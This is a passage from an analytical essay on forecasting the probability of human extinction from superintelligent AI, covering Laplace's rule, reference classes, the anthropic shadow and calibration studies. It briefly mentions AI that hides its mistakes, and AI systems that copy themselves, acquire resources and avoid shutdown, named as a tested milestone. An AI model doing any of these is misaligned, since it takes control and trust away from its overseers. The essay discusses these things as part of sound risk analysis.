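For example, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for about 80 years. With n = 80, the rule gives a chance of 1/82, or 1.2%, that somebody uses one next year. Under the same rule, the chance rises to 80/161, or about 50%, over the next 80 years and to 93% over the next thousand.

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. If the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, he calculated, the odds that it would rise tomorrow were about 1.8 million to one. But he added that somebody who understood why the sun rises should put the odds far higher, because the rule uses only the number of trials.

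Estimating risk only from how long something has gone without happening can lead to absurd results. An 80-year-old has gone 80 years without dying, so this rule gives her a 1.2% chance of dying in the next year and an even chance of living to 160. Her real chance of dying in the next year is around 5%, because the risk of death rises with age. The risk of nuclear war has also changed, as more countries have acquired nuclear weapons and relations between them have improved or worsened.

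The result also depends on the starting assumption. Another common assumption, which gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1, roughly halves the chance for next year, to 1/162. Counting in months instead of years hardly changes the result. Eighty years is 960 months, and the chance of at least one event in the next 12 is 12/973, still about 1.2%.

But the unit of time matters a great deal when there is no record. For the first year in which a superintelligence exists, n is zero. The rule gives a 50% chance of disaster that year if we count in years, 92% in months, and 99.7% in days, though none of these numbers is based on any information about superintelligence.

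We can't estimate the risk from superintelligence by counting the 200,000 years or more that our species has survived, because no superintelligence existed in any of those years. That count would put the risk for next year at about one in 200,000, but relying on it would be like using a driver's accident-free record to work out the chance of crashing a plane on a first attempt to fly one.

### Choosing a reference class

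When an event has happened k times in n trials, Laplace's rule gives it a chance of (k + 1)/(n + 2) in the next trial. The table uses this rule to show how much the choice of reference class matters. Its counts are made up, but people on different sides might offer similar ones.

| Reference class | Cases | Disasters | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major new technologies | 100 | 0 | 1.0% |
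| Arrivals of a more capable species or society | 10 | 6 | 58% |
| Prophecies of doom | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |

Someone who gives each class equal weight will start at about 20%, nearly all of it from the second class. Reducing the weight of the second class to a tenth lowers the starting probability to about 6.5%. Weighting the classes doesn't settle the disagreement, because people then have to argue about the weights.

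The number of disasters in the second class also depends on what counts as a disaster. There are many if it means that a group loses control of its land and future, but far fewer if it means that everyone dies, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Neanderthals died out after modern humans spread into Europe, though researchers still argue about why. Europeans took most of the Americas from the people who lived there, and a huge number of those people died, but millions of their descendants are alive today.

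Forecasters face the same problem with more ordinary events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, or forced changes of currency.

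Tetlock thinks comparing an event with similar past events is useful even when the event looks unique. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is ever clearly correct, but think human extinction from AI is much less like any past event than Greece leaving the eurozone was. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

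A lack of past cases doesn't always prevent a good estimate. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how much energy an impact would need to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. We have no comparable way to extrapolate from small AI accidents to extinction. Asteroids of all sizes obey the same physics, but an AI that can hide its mistakes may behave very differently from one that can't.

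### The argument that doom never comes

Prophecies of doom have a terrible record. Thousands of followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. The radio evangelist Harold Camping announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. Secular forecasters have done badly too. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but nothing close to that happened.

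This is good evidence that people can become convinced of a coming disaster without good reason. Believers have also often had sophisticated arguments. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere worries that a small group of clever people has spent years developing the case for AI doom, while those who found it unconvincing mostly moved on. He compares this with Christian apologists, who have a prepared answer to every common objection because few atheists spend their careers looking for better objections. This makes winning most of the arguments weaker evidence than it seems, though, as he admits, it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

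A record of failed predictions counts more heavily against confident forecasts than against moderate ones. If 20 people each give a 90% chance to a different, independent disaster, their forecasts imply a one in 10²⁰ chance that none of the disasters happens. If they each give 10%, the implied chance is about 12%. Twenty failures would therefore show that the first group was badly overconfident but would be unsurprising for the second.

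Some warnings of large disasters have also proved right. In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker says that assuming things will go on much as before is a reasonable default for most questions but works badly when something new appears. On 31 January 2020, the news site Vox asked on Twitter whether the new coronavirus would be a deadly pandemic, and answered "No." A week later, its reporter Kelsey Piper wrote that nobody knew enough to be so reassuring. Even the bad outcome she described, with tens of thousands of deaths, was far milder than what followed.

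Some predictions of disaster fail because people act on them. In the 1970s, chemists warned that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase the gases out, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. We should not count this as a failed prediction. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that people prevented the disaster, so we need evidence that their actions made a difference. For ozone, scientists could measure the harmful gases in the air. The evidence is weaker for the "millennium bug", which programmers feared would crash computers on 1 January 2000. They spent years fixing it and little went wrong, but little went wrong even in countries that had prepared much less.

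A forecast about what a superintelligence would do can't fail in a year when none exists. Ehrlich said when the famines would come, so by 1980 it was clear that he was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date, so the years that pass without a superintelligence count neither against their forecast nor for it.

### Warnings without a date

Scott Alexander defends warnings of this kind in his essay *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024). In his main example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug, and the doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor warns against going higher, and is apparently wrong again at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

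Alexander concludes that if someone says an inevitable event might happen now and it happens later, that doesn't count as a failed prediction. To check this with numbers, suppose the doctor is 90% sure that some dose up to 1,000 mg is fatal, and thinks the fatal level is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The patient raises the dose by 250 mg at a time.

| Highest dose survived | Chance that some dose up to 1,000 mg is fatal | Chance that the next increase is fatal |
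|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 22.5% |
| 250 mg | 87% | 29% |
| 500 mg | 82% | 41% |
| 750 mg | 69% | 69% |

When a doctor gradually raises a drug's dose, each safe dose makes them a little less sure that the drug is dangerous, but the next increase seems riskier. Under Laplace's rule, the estimated risk of the next trial falls each time the event doesn't happen, because every trial is the same. Which calculation applies to AI depends on whether each new system is another trial of the same kind or a higher dose. The comparison with doses seems closer, because developers keep making their systems more capable.

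But the doctor's growing fear depends on being nearly sure at the start that the drug has a fatal dose. If the doctor had initially put the chance of that at only 10%, the chance that the next increase is fatal would begin at 2.5% and reach 2.7% after 750 mg. Doctors have good reason to expect a fatal dose, since almost anything is poisonous in large enough amounts. People disagree about whether AI has such a threshold, and Alexander's example can't settle that. It shows only that a run of harmless systems is weak evidence against a danger that appears at a higher level.

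The warnings also have to be as mild as the doctor's. If nothing goes wrong at the first step, somebody who gave trouble there a 22.5% chance loses little, but a 95% chance was a bad forecast. We should quickly stop trusting a person who keeps moving a confident prediction to the next step.

### Could we have observed anything else?

Another reply to the record of failed prophecies is that if a forecast of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to count it. Survivors always find that every such forecast has failed, whether extinction was likely or not. This reply doesn't apply to Ehrlich's forecast of famine, because many people would have survived and could have reported that he was right. But it might seem to make the record useless as evidence about extinction.

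Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this idea mainly for natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. They call the part of history that no survivor could observe the *anthropic shadow*, and argue that it makes us underestimate how often such disasters happen.

In their simplest model, a disaster has a chance P of happening in some period, and humanity has a chance Q of surviving it. We know that we survived the period, so the probability that it contained a disaster is

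PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a giant eruption had an even chance of happening (P = 0.5) and we had a one-in-ten chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1). The formula then gives an estimate of 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. Ćirković and colleagues say the true probability is 5.5 times this estimate. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they conclude that we should put no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

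They grant that other evidence can reduce the problem. For example, astronomers can look for supernovae in other galaxies, where an explosion wouldn't have stopped us from existing. Tegmark and Bostrom had repaired the collider safety argument in a similar way in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). They reasoned that if catastrophes often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that had formed early. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such catastrophes are rare.

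The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the anthropic shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he agrees that survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. But he says that our survival is also evidence of a low rate, and that the two effects cancel out.

Our survival can be strong evidence that giant eruptions are unlikely. Imagine two possible worlds, one with a 50% chance of a giant eruption in each period and the other with a 5% chance. In both, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Their chance of lasting ten periods is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%, in the dangerous world and 0.955¹⁰, or about 63%, in the safer one. If we began by thinking the two worlds equally likely, our survival alone should lower the probability we assign to the dangerous one to about 0.4%.

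Next, suppose we dig up the geological record and find k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal. If each period has a chance p of an eruption and each eruption leaves survivors with a chance q, the probability of this record is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k eruptions among n periods. The last factor, qᵏ, is the same whatever p is, so it can't favour one value of p over another. What remains is the usual formula for k heads in n tosses of a coin, and the value of p that fits best is k/n, the rate we observe. The formula that Ćirković and colleagues give for a series of disasters has the same form.

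Thomas illustrates the point with a Martian called Jill, who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She could have discovered that a supervolcano had killed everybody here. Instead she finds that humanity has survived, and takes this as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Thomas says that a human with the same information should draw the same conclusion, even though no human could have discovered that everybody had died.

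Part of Thomas's argument is open to dispute, because the number of people who ever live depends on how many disasters happen, and some theories of how to reason about one's own existence make this number affect the probabilities. He thinks ordinary reasoning about chance shouldn't have to wait until philosophers agree on such a theory. The essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* reaches a similar result using one of the rival theories, under which you reason as if you were an observer picked at random. In its example, the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending in nuclear extinction, and both possibilities start out equally likely. Once we learn that we survived, the probability of the 99% possibility should fall to 1.1%.

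Thomas's argument seems right, and it weakens the reply that survivors could only ever have observed failed prophecies of extinction. Our survival still counts against people who gave past dangers a 90% chance of killing everyone. It tells us much less about superintelligence, because humanity hasn't faced one yet. For the same reason, the anthropic shadow can't be hiding past disasters caused by superintelligence.

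### Should anyone state a number?

If the reference class is so uncertain, it might be better not to give a probability at all. Narayanan and Kapoor take roughly this view for public policy, though they don't object to forecasting as research. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. There are no past cases of human extinction from AI and no reliable theory of it, and well-informed people's estimates of its probability differ by a factor of 100 or more.

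*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster's record on other questions can't make up for a missing base rate. It compares an imaginary forecaster who gives the true probability of every event with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. The paper estimates that reliably showing the first to be better would take around a hundred million forecasts with a common scoring rule called the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with another, the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate tiny risks without anyone noticing.

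That is a good reason to distrust the difference between 1% and one in a million. It is a much weaker objection to testing people who claim to be nearly certain, since anyone who often says 99% and is often wrong will soon have a bad record. But a good record on elections wouldn't show that the forecaster understood superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they advise against restricting AI development. They argue that a state needs to justify limits on people's freedom with reasons the public can examine, and that a guess isn't enough. One reader replied that if nobody knows the risk, governments should also want policies that work if the risk is high, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would probably increase the danger. This criticism is fair, because putting the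 burden of proof on people who want restrictions may be right politically, but it doesn't make the forecast that restrictions would probably increase the danger any more reliable.

The economist Tyler Cowen went further on his blog in 2023, arguing that AI is returning us to a period of radical change whose long-term results nobody can foresee. He compared us to people who lived when printing was new and couldn't have predicted its effects. He regards extinction as one distant possibility among many, and thinks we should go ahead with AI, partly because rival countries would otherwise develop it first.

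Alexander replied that Cowen had committed the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, which is arguing that because nobody knows what will happen, things will be fine. If astronomers saw a huge alien starship approaching, we would have no base rate for what alien starships do, but few people would find this reassuring. He added that if we know nothing about whether a claim is true, we should give it a 50% probability, so a much lower probability needs evidence.

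Alexander is right that ignorance isn't evidence of safety. The 50% is more doubtful because it depends on dividing the future into just two possibilities, and van Fraassen's cube factory showed that such probabilities change with how the possibilities are described. Cowen could say that he is comparing two unknowns, since a halt might have terrible results that nobody can foresee. But then he needs a reason to think a halt is the worse gamble, and uncertainty alone doesn't give him one.

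Zucker also dislikes it when people refuse to take a view, which he sees as a way of never being wrong. He advises people to form a rough estimate, act on it and revise it when they learn more. If an asteroid had a 10% chance of hitting the Earth, he says, we would start preparing without waiting for certainty.

Other people would give a range or a distribution instead of a single probability. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that a single average is misleading when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The average risk is 5.9%, almost six times the risk in the more likely case.

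The average is still the right number for somebody who has to decide today, because it is their overall chance of disaster. The distribution becomes useful if they can wait and learn which level of risk is the true one. A government that would accept a 2% risk but not a 5.9% risk might therefore fund research before committing to a long halt, as long as waiting isn't dangerous in itself.

Sempere puts the risk at about 10% and thinks estimates of 80% or more are probably mistaken. Because he doesn't trust long-range forecasts, he favours measures such as bunkers, which would also protect people from dangers nobody has thought of. Bunkers might help in a pandemic or a nuclear war, but they would be little use against a superintelligence trying to kill everyone.

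Often a decision-maker needs to know only whether the risk is above some threshold. Suppose a government is considering a safety rule that would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost 1% as much as the catastrophe would. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 2%. Somebody who puts the risk between 5% and 60% should adopt the rule, and somebody who puts it at 1% or less should reject it. Only a person whose range includes 2% needs a narrower estimate. Refusing to estimate the risk doesn't avoid the choice, because the government will still either adopt the rule or not.

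## How near-certain forecasts have turned out

When somebody says they are 99% sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone, it helps to know how often people that sure are right. Nobody can check this for extinction, but researchers have checked it for thousands of questions about politics, prices and the weather. In most of these studies, people who were nearly certain were wrong far more often than they expected.

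### Experts who were sure

Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments for almost 20 years, starting in 1984. In *Expert Political judgment*, Collins explains that for each question, an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, reports that across 82,361 predictions by 284 experts, outcomes the experts gave little or no chance happened about 15% of the time, and about 27% of their sure things failed to happen.

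The scale was coarse, so an expert who was 96% sure would have had to round up to ten points. But even if the experts were 95% sure of every forecast they gave ten points, only 5% of those forecasts should have failed.

Each of Tetlock's questions had three possible outcomes, one of which had to happen, so his experts were ruling out things that were fairly likely to begin with. They would have done much better on a question like whether the sun would rise. We therefore can't conclude that anything experts call impossible has a 15% chance of happening.

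The experts had some skill, but they were much too confident in it. Popular accounts often say that they did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, deny that the study showed this. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), many of the experts whose forecasts were badly wrong insisted that they had nearly been right.

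### Ranges that should hardly ever miss

You can also express near-certainty by giving a range. Alpert and Raiffa, in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, a study they first circulated in 1969, asked students to estimate unknown quantities. For each one, some students gave a low figure that they thought had a 1% chance of being too high, and a high figure that they thought had a 1% chance of being too low. The truth should have fallen outside these ranges 2% of the time. Other groups received different instructions. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, list the results:

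| What the students gave | Number of ranges | Truth fell outside | Should have fallen outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 98% range | 880 | 46% | 2% |
| A 99.8% range | 500 | 40% | 0.2% |
| The lowest and highest possible values | 700 | 47% | 0% |

Students who had to be sure enough to allow only a 1 in 500 chance of error missed nearly as often as those allowed a 1 in 50 chance. At these high levels of confidence, how sure the students claimed to be was almost no guide to how accurate they were.

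The students' 50% ranges were also too narrow. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes Alpert and Raiffa's finding that twice as many true values fell outside these ranges as inside them. Later researchers got similar results. Haran's dissertation on overconfidence cites a 1999 study in which 90% ranges typically contained the right answer about half the time.

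Alpert and Raiffa told some groups how badly they had done and urged them to widen their ranges. In two of these groups, misses fell from 39% to 23%. In another, they fell from 21% to 9%, still more than four times the target.

Having good data didn't necessarily help. In an experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 31 people forecast 14 quantities, such as the consumer price index, after seeing how each had changed in the past. The true value fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if they had used the lowest and highest past values as their range.

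Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested that people start with a best guess and don't move far enough away from it. This may be why the form of the question matters. Other researchers found that people who had to name their own limits for a value missed the truth 34% of the time. When the researchers instead named a value and asked how likely the truth was to exceed it, the ranges implied by people's answers missed only 5% of the time. "Superintelligence would kill everyone" is either true or false, so the 46% figure probably exaggerates how often somebody who is 98% sure of such a claim would be wrong.

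Weather forecasters did much better in two experiments. They gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time, and actually missed 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in the other. They had years of practice and found out the next day whether they had been right. But these experiments didn't test near-certainty. A different group of weather forecasters, who forecast up to five days ahead, did badly.

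How far ahead students had to forecast also mattered in a business simulation about an imaginary factory. Outcomes fell outside their 98% ranges 7% of the time for events one day away, 24% for two days and 32% for three.

### The best forecasters

A *superforecaster* is someone selected for unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments with scored questions. The name comes from tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Karvetski (2021) says superforecasters routinely placed in the top 2% for accuracy. That paper, *Superforecasters*, comes from the company that sells their forecasts.

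This shows that some people are much better at forecasting than others, but it is weaker evidence of how accurate their near-certain forecasts are. According to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Tetlock's team studied over a million forecasts in those tournaments, but these covered only about 500 events. If a thousand people are 99% sure that the same candidate will win the presidency, they will all be right or all be wrong. If everybody was nearly sure of the answer for one event in ten, that would give about 50 results, and even if none of them was a miss, the true error rate could still be 5%.

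IARPA also scored forecasts with the *Brier score*, which hardly penalizes excessive certainty. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster's surest claims come true 98% of the time, they will average 0.0196 on those claims by saying 98%, and 0.0200 by saying 100%. It would take an enormous number of questions to detect that difference.

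Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus. According to a comment in the forum thread *Is there any information on how well-calibrated the community predictions are*, users' 90% predictions came true about 85% of the time, and their 95% predictions about 90% of the time. The commenter found predictions at 1% and 99% obviously overconfident. These users were far better calibrated than Tetlock's experts, but their 95% predictions still failed about twice as often as they should have.

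### What a wrong 99% costs

The *logarithmic score* penalizes false certainty much more heavily. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Probability given to a claim | Penalty if it is true | Penalty if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.908 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite |

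If you raise your forecast from 90% to 99%, you save 0.095 when the claim is true and lose 2.303 when it is false. If q is the chance that the claim is true, you break even when

0.095 × q = 2.303 × (1 − q)

which gives q = 0.96. Going to 99% therefore improves your expected score only if the claim is true more than about 96% of the time. Under the Brier score, you would break even at 94.5%. To gain from going on to 99.9%, you need claims that are true more than 99.6% of the time.

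If you say 99% about claims that are true 73% of the time, as the sure things in Tetlock's study were, your average logarithmic penalty will be 1.25, compared with 0.693 if you say 50% about everything. Saying 99% gives a lower penalty than saying 50% only if you are right more than 85% of the time.

### Three hundred forecasts without a miss

Suppose you want to prove that no more than 1% of your near-certain forecasts fail. If your true error rate is 1%, the chance of getting n independent forecasts right in a row is 0.99ⁿ. For a perfect record to show with 95% confidence that your error rate is below 1%, this chance has to be at most 5%, so

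n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

You would therefore need 299 forecasts without a miss, 473 with one miss, or 628 with two. To support Yudkowsky's 99.5% in the same way, you would need 598 without a miss.

It is hard to make 299 forecasts without a mistake. Someone with a 1% error rate has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake, and even someone with a 0.1% error rate has about a 25% chance.

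The forecasts also have to be independent and about equally hard, so 299 correct predictions about the sunrise wouldn't count. For events like human extinction, nobody will ever have even one result to add to their record. So nobody can demonstrate that they are calibrated at 99% on such events, and anyone who claims that the risk is 99%, or that it is below 1%, has to defend the claim with an argument.

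Showing that somebody is overconfident takes far fewer forecasts. If a person makes ten independent forecasts at 99% and gets two wrong, they were either very unlucky or overconfident. A calibrated person would get two or more wrong only about 0.4% of the time.

### Forecasts that took 25 years

Most tournament questions ask about the next few months or years. Tetlock also asked some people to forecast much further ahead, and in 2022 he and his colleagues could check their forecasts. In 1988, 13 people had estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also estimated which countries' borders would change.

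| Subject | Forecasters | Forecasts above 50% that failed | Forecasts below 50% where the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 15 of 66 (23%) | 18 of 792 (2%) |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 37 of 83 (45%) | 65 of 1,711 (4%) |
| Borders | Specialists | 18 of 74 (24%) | 96 of 1,066 (9%) |
| Borders | Others | 41 of 151 (27%) | 214 of 2,238 (10%) |

These figures group forecasts of 60% with forecasts of 100%, so they don't show how often near-certain forecasts failed. But when forecasters thought a change was likely, they were wrong about a quarter of the time or more. They did much better when they expected things to stay the same, partly because changes were rare. Over 25 years, only 12% of the possible nuclear changes and 23% of the possible border changes happened. The researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

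The same people estimated the risk of nuclear war. On average, the specialists on nuclear weapons put it at 5% over ten years, and the others put it at 13%. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists scored better. But Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse than the others.

Forecasters who play down the risk of disaster will usually look better until a disaster happens. Suppose one person always puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another always says 10%. Under the logarithmic score, the first person scores slightly better each time nothing happens, but a single catastrophe would cancel about 44 of those gains. Tetlock and colleagues recommend this score for extreme risks because it strongly discourages forecasters from dismissing them.

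### When a group should be surer than its members

If many people give similar probabilities, the group can sometimes be more confident than any of its members. Tetlock explains why with an example in the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*. Several advisers each tell a leader that something has a 70% chance of being true, but each relies on different evidence, such as code-breaking. If they combined their evidence, they would all be more than 70% sure. Forecasters who move a group's average closer to 0 or 1 for this reason call it *extremising*.

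A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. If an adviser begins with even odds and ends at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, their evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. We can multiply the ratios of independent pieces of evidence, so two such advisers should together reach odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. Three should reach 93%, and five almost 99%. If all five got their evidence from the same report, the combined probability is still 70%.

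In a 2014 paper, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremising. First, each person holds back because they know they are missing information that others have. Second, random errors pull an average towards 50%, because somebody who ought to say 97% can be too low by 30 points but too high by only three. Using the median mostly avoids this second problem. In the same year, Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed averaging the logarithms of people's odds and multiplying the result by a number greater than 1. Multiplying by 2 turns a 70% forecast into 84%, the same result as combining the forecasts of two independent advisers who each say 70%.

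In a 2015 master class for Edge, Tetlock named extremising as one of four things that helped his team in the IARPA tournaments. He also discussed the hunt for Osama bin Laden. President Obama's advisers gave chances from 35% to 95% that bin Laden was in a particular compound, with a median of about 75%. To decide whether to be more confident than 75%, Obama would have needed to know how much of their evidence the advisers shared.

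The method is less useful for superintelligence. If ten people each began with even odds and used independent evidence to reach a 90% chance of disaster, their combined odds would be about 3.5 billion to one. But people worried about AI have mostly read the same arguments, and none of them has observed a superintelligence. Ten of them might deserve hardly more confidence than one. The same is true of ten sceptics who all rely on the fact that earlier predictions of doom failed.

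We also need to know where people started, because extremising should move a forecast away from the starting point, which isn't always 50%. Suppose two people with independent evidence both put the risk of extinction from AI at 5%. If they started at 1%, each has found evidence of danger, and the combined estimate is 22%. If they started at 50%, each has found evidence of safety, and the combined estimate is 0.3%. People don't agree on a starting point for this question.

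In the 25-year study, a method meant to combine different people's evidence did best for forecasts of 5 and 10 years. At 25 years, a simple average did slightly better. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people's disagreements at that range were mostly random error. Disagreements about AI in 2100 may also be mostly random error, in which case averaging the forecasts makes sense but extremising them doesn't.

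### What forecasters say about AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100 and tried to change each other's minds. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

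The institute then tried to find out why. In 2023, it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, most of them superforecasters, and had them study the question together for eight weeks. By the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

The researchers found that misunderstanding didn't explain much of the gap, because people on both sides could describe the other side's arguments and still disagreed. The two groups also had similar expectations for the next few years, and both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When the researchers looked for something that could happen by 2030 and change people's minds, the best candidate was an independent evaluator finding that AI systems could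 copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning whether this had happened would have narrowed the gap by only about one percentage point.

The two groups disagreed more about what would happen later. The sceptics expected slower change and thought society would have time to adapt. They also thought a prediction as drastic as human extinction needed very strong evidence. The worried group thought creating something more intelligent than humans was obviously dangerous, and that the burden of proof should be on anyone who called it safe. However, the sceptics put the chance of a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years at about 30%, close to the worried group's 40%.

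AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, and the average was about 16%. A different set of respondents estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause, so the answers evidently depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

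Forecasts can also depend on how the forecaster breaks the question down. In *How Not To Predict The Future*, Hickman, an analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute and a member of Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, estimated the risk from AI in two ways. She got 16.1% when she put her own numbers into Carlsmith's six steps, and 1.7% when she used a colleague's list, which asks whether an AI would have the motive, means and opportunity to destroy humanity. She advises averaging several such answers.

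Hickman also gives an example in which near-certainty was correct. In September 2022, a forecasting site asked whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. Hickman thought of many ways Xi might lose the position, gave each a small probability and arrived at only a 72% chance that Xi would stay. The crowd said 94%, and Xi stayed.

None of these AI figures is conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, but a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of disaster and at least a 50% chance of superintelligence can't put the risk of disaster above 10% if one is built. Most forecasters therefore seem to think disaster is far less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares do, and to be far below MIRI's "upward of 90%". This disagreement doesn't prove Yudkowsky wrong, but he can't cite the forecasters' judgement to support his confidence.

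It is hard to say which group of forecasters deserves more trust. In the 25-year study, specialists forecast better than other people on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Hickman describes a superforecaster, a former diplomat who had worked on China for years, who at first did worse on questions about China than on questions about Africa. Knowing a subject well can make it harder to notice when you are wrong. The experts' estimates may also be higher partly because of who chooses to enter the field, a concern Sempere shares.

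### Did forecasters who missed AI's progress also miss its danger?

Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Both groups also expected slower progress than occurred on several standard AI tests, though the experts came closer.

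Forecasters haven't always erred in this direction. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 early questions about when AI would reach various milestones. Seven had already happened, six of them sooner than people expected. Only milestones that came early could have been counted by then, so these results don't show that people underestimated progress. The Metaculus crowd had given five of the milestones at least a 75% chance of happening by that time, and only two of those had happened. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* reviewed 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones, and found that the crowd's AI forecasts did better than simple baselines.

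Forecasters can underestimate how fast AI will improve without underestimating how dangerous it will be. Suppose a superforecaster arrived at a 0.38% chance of AI killing everyone by giving superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 0.76% chance of killing everyone if it does. If they learned that superintelligence was certain to arrive, their total would only double, to 0.76%. To reach 10%, they would have to raise their estimate of how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone once it arrives.

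The sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI this century, so convincing them that it will arrive would hardly change their 0.12% estimate. Correcting their timeline might change it more, because they were counting on society having time to adapt. If AI arrives decades earlier than they expected, there will be less time to make it safe or to notice that something has gone wrong.

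Superforecasters do well on most questions by assuming that the world will change slowly. This assumption probably led them to expect too little from AI, and it may also make their estimates of extinction risk too low. But when the institute compared the tournament's participants, it found no clear link between how accurate they had been on short-term questions and how much risk they saw, so the short-term results don't clearly strengthen the case for adopting the higher estimates.

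The superforecasters gave a 97.7% chance that there would be no gold medal by 2025 and were wrong, which is a good reason to distrust very low estimates. Someone who had relied on their 0.38% estimate might reasonably raise it to several per cent. Raising it to 99% is much harder to justify, because the forecasters' record on mathematics contests is not evidence of what a superintelligence would want.

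## Testing a forecast of the end state before it arrives

Nobody can check the forecast that a superintelligence would kill everyone until somebody builds one. But the forecast depends on a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals, and if that theory is true, we might see some sign of it in the AI systems that developers already train.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares have no theory that anyone could check in this way. They published the piece on the website of Mechanize, the company they founded. Mechanize sells AI developers simulated work tasks for training their systems, so it would lose its market if governments stopped AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares want.

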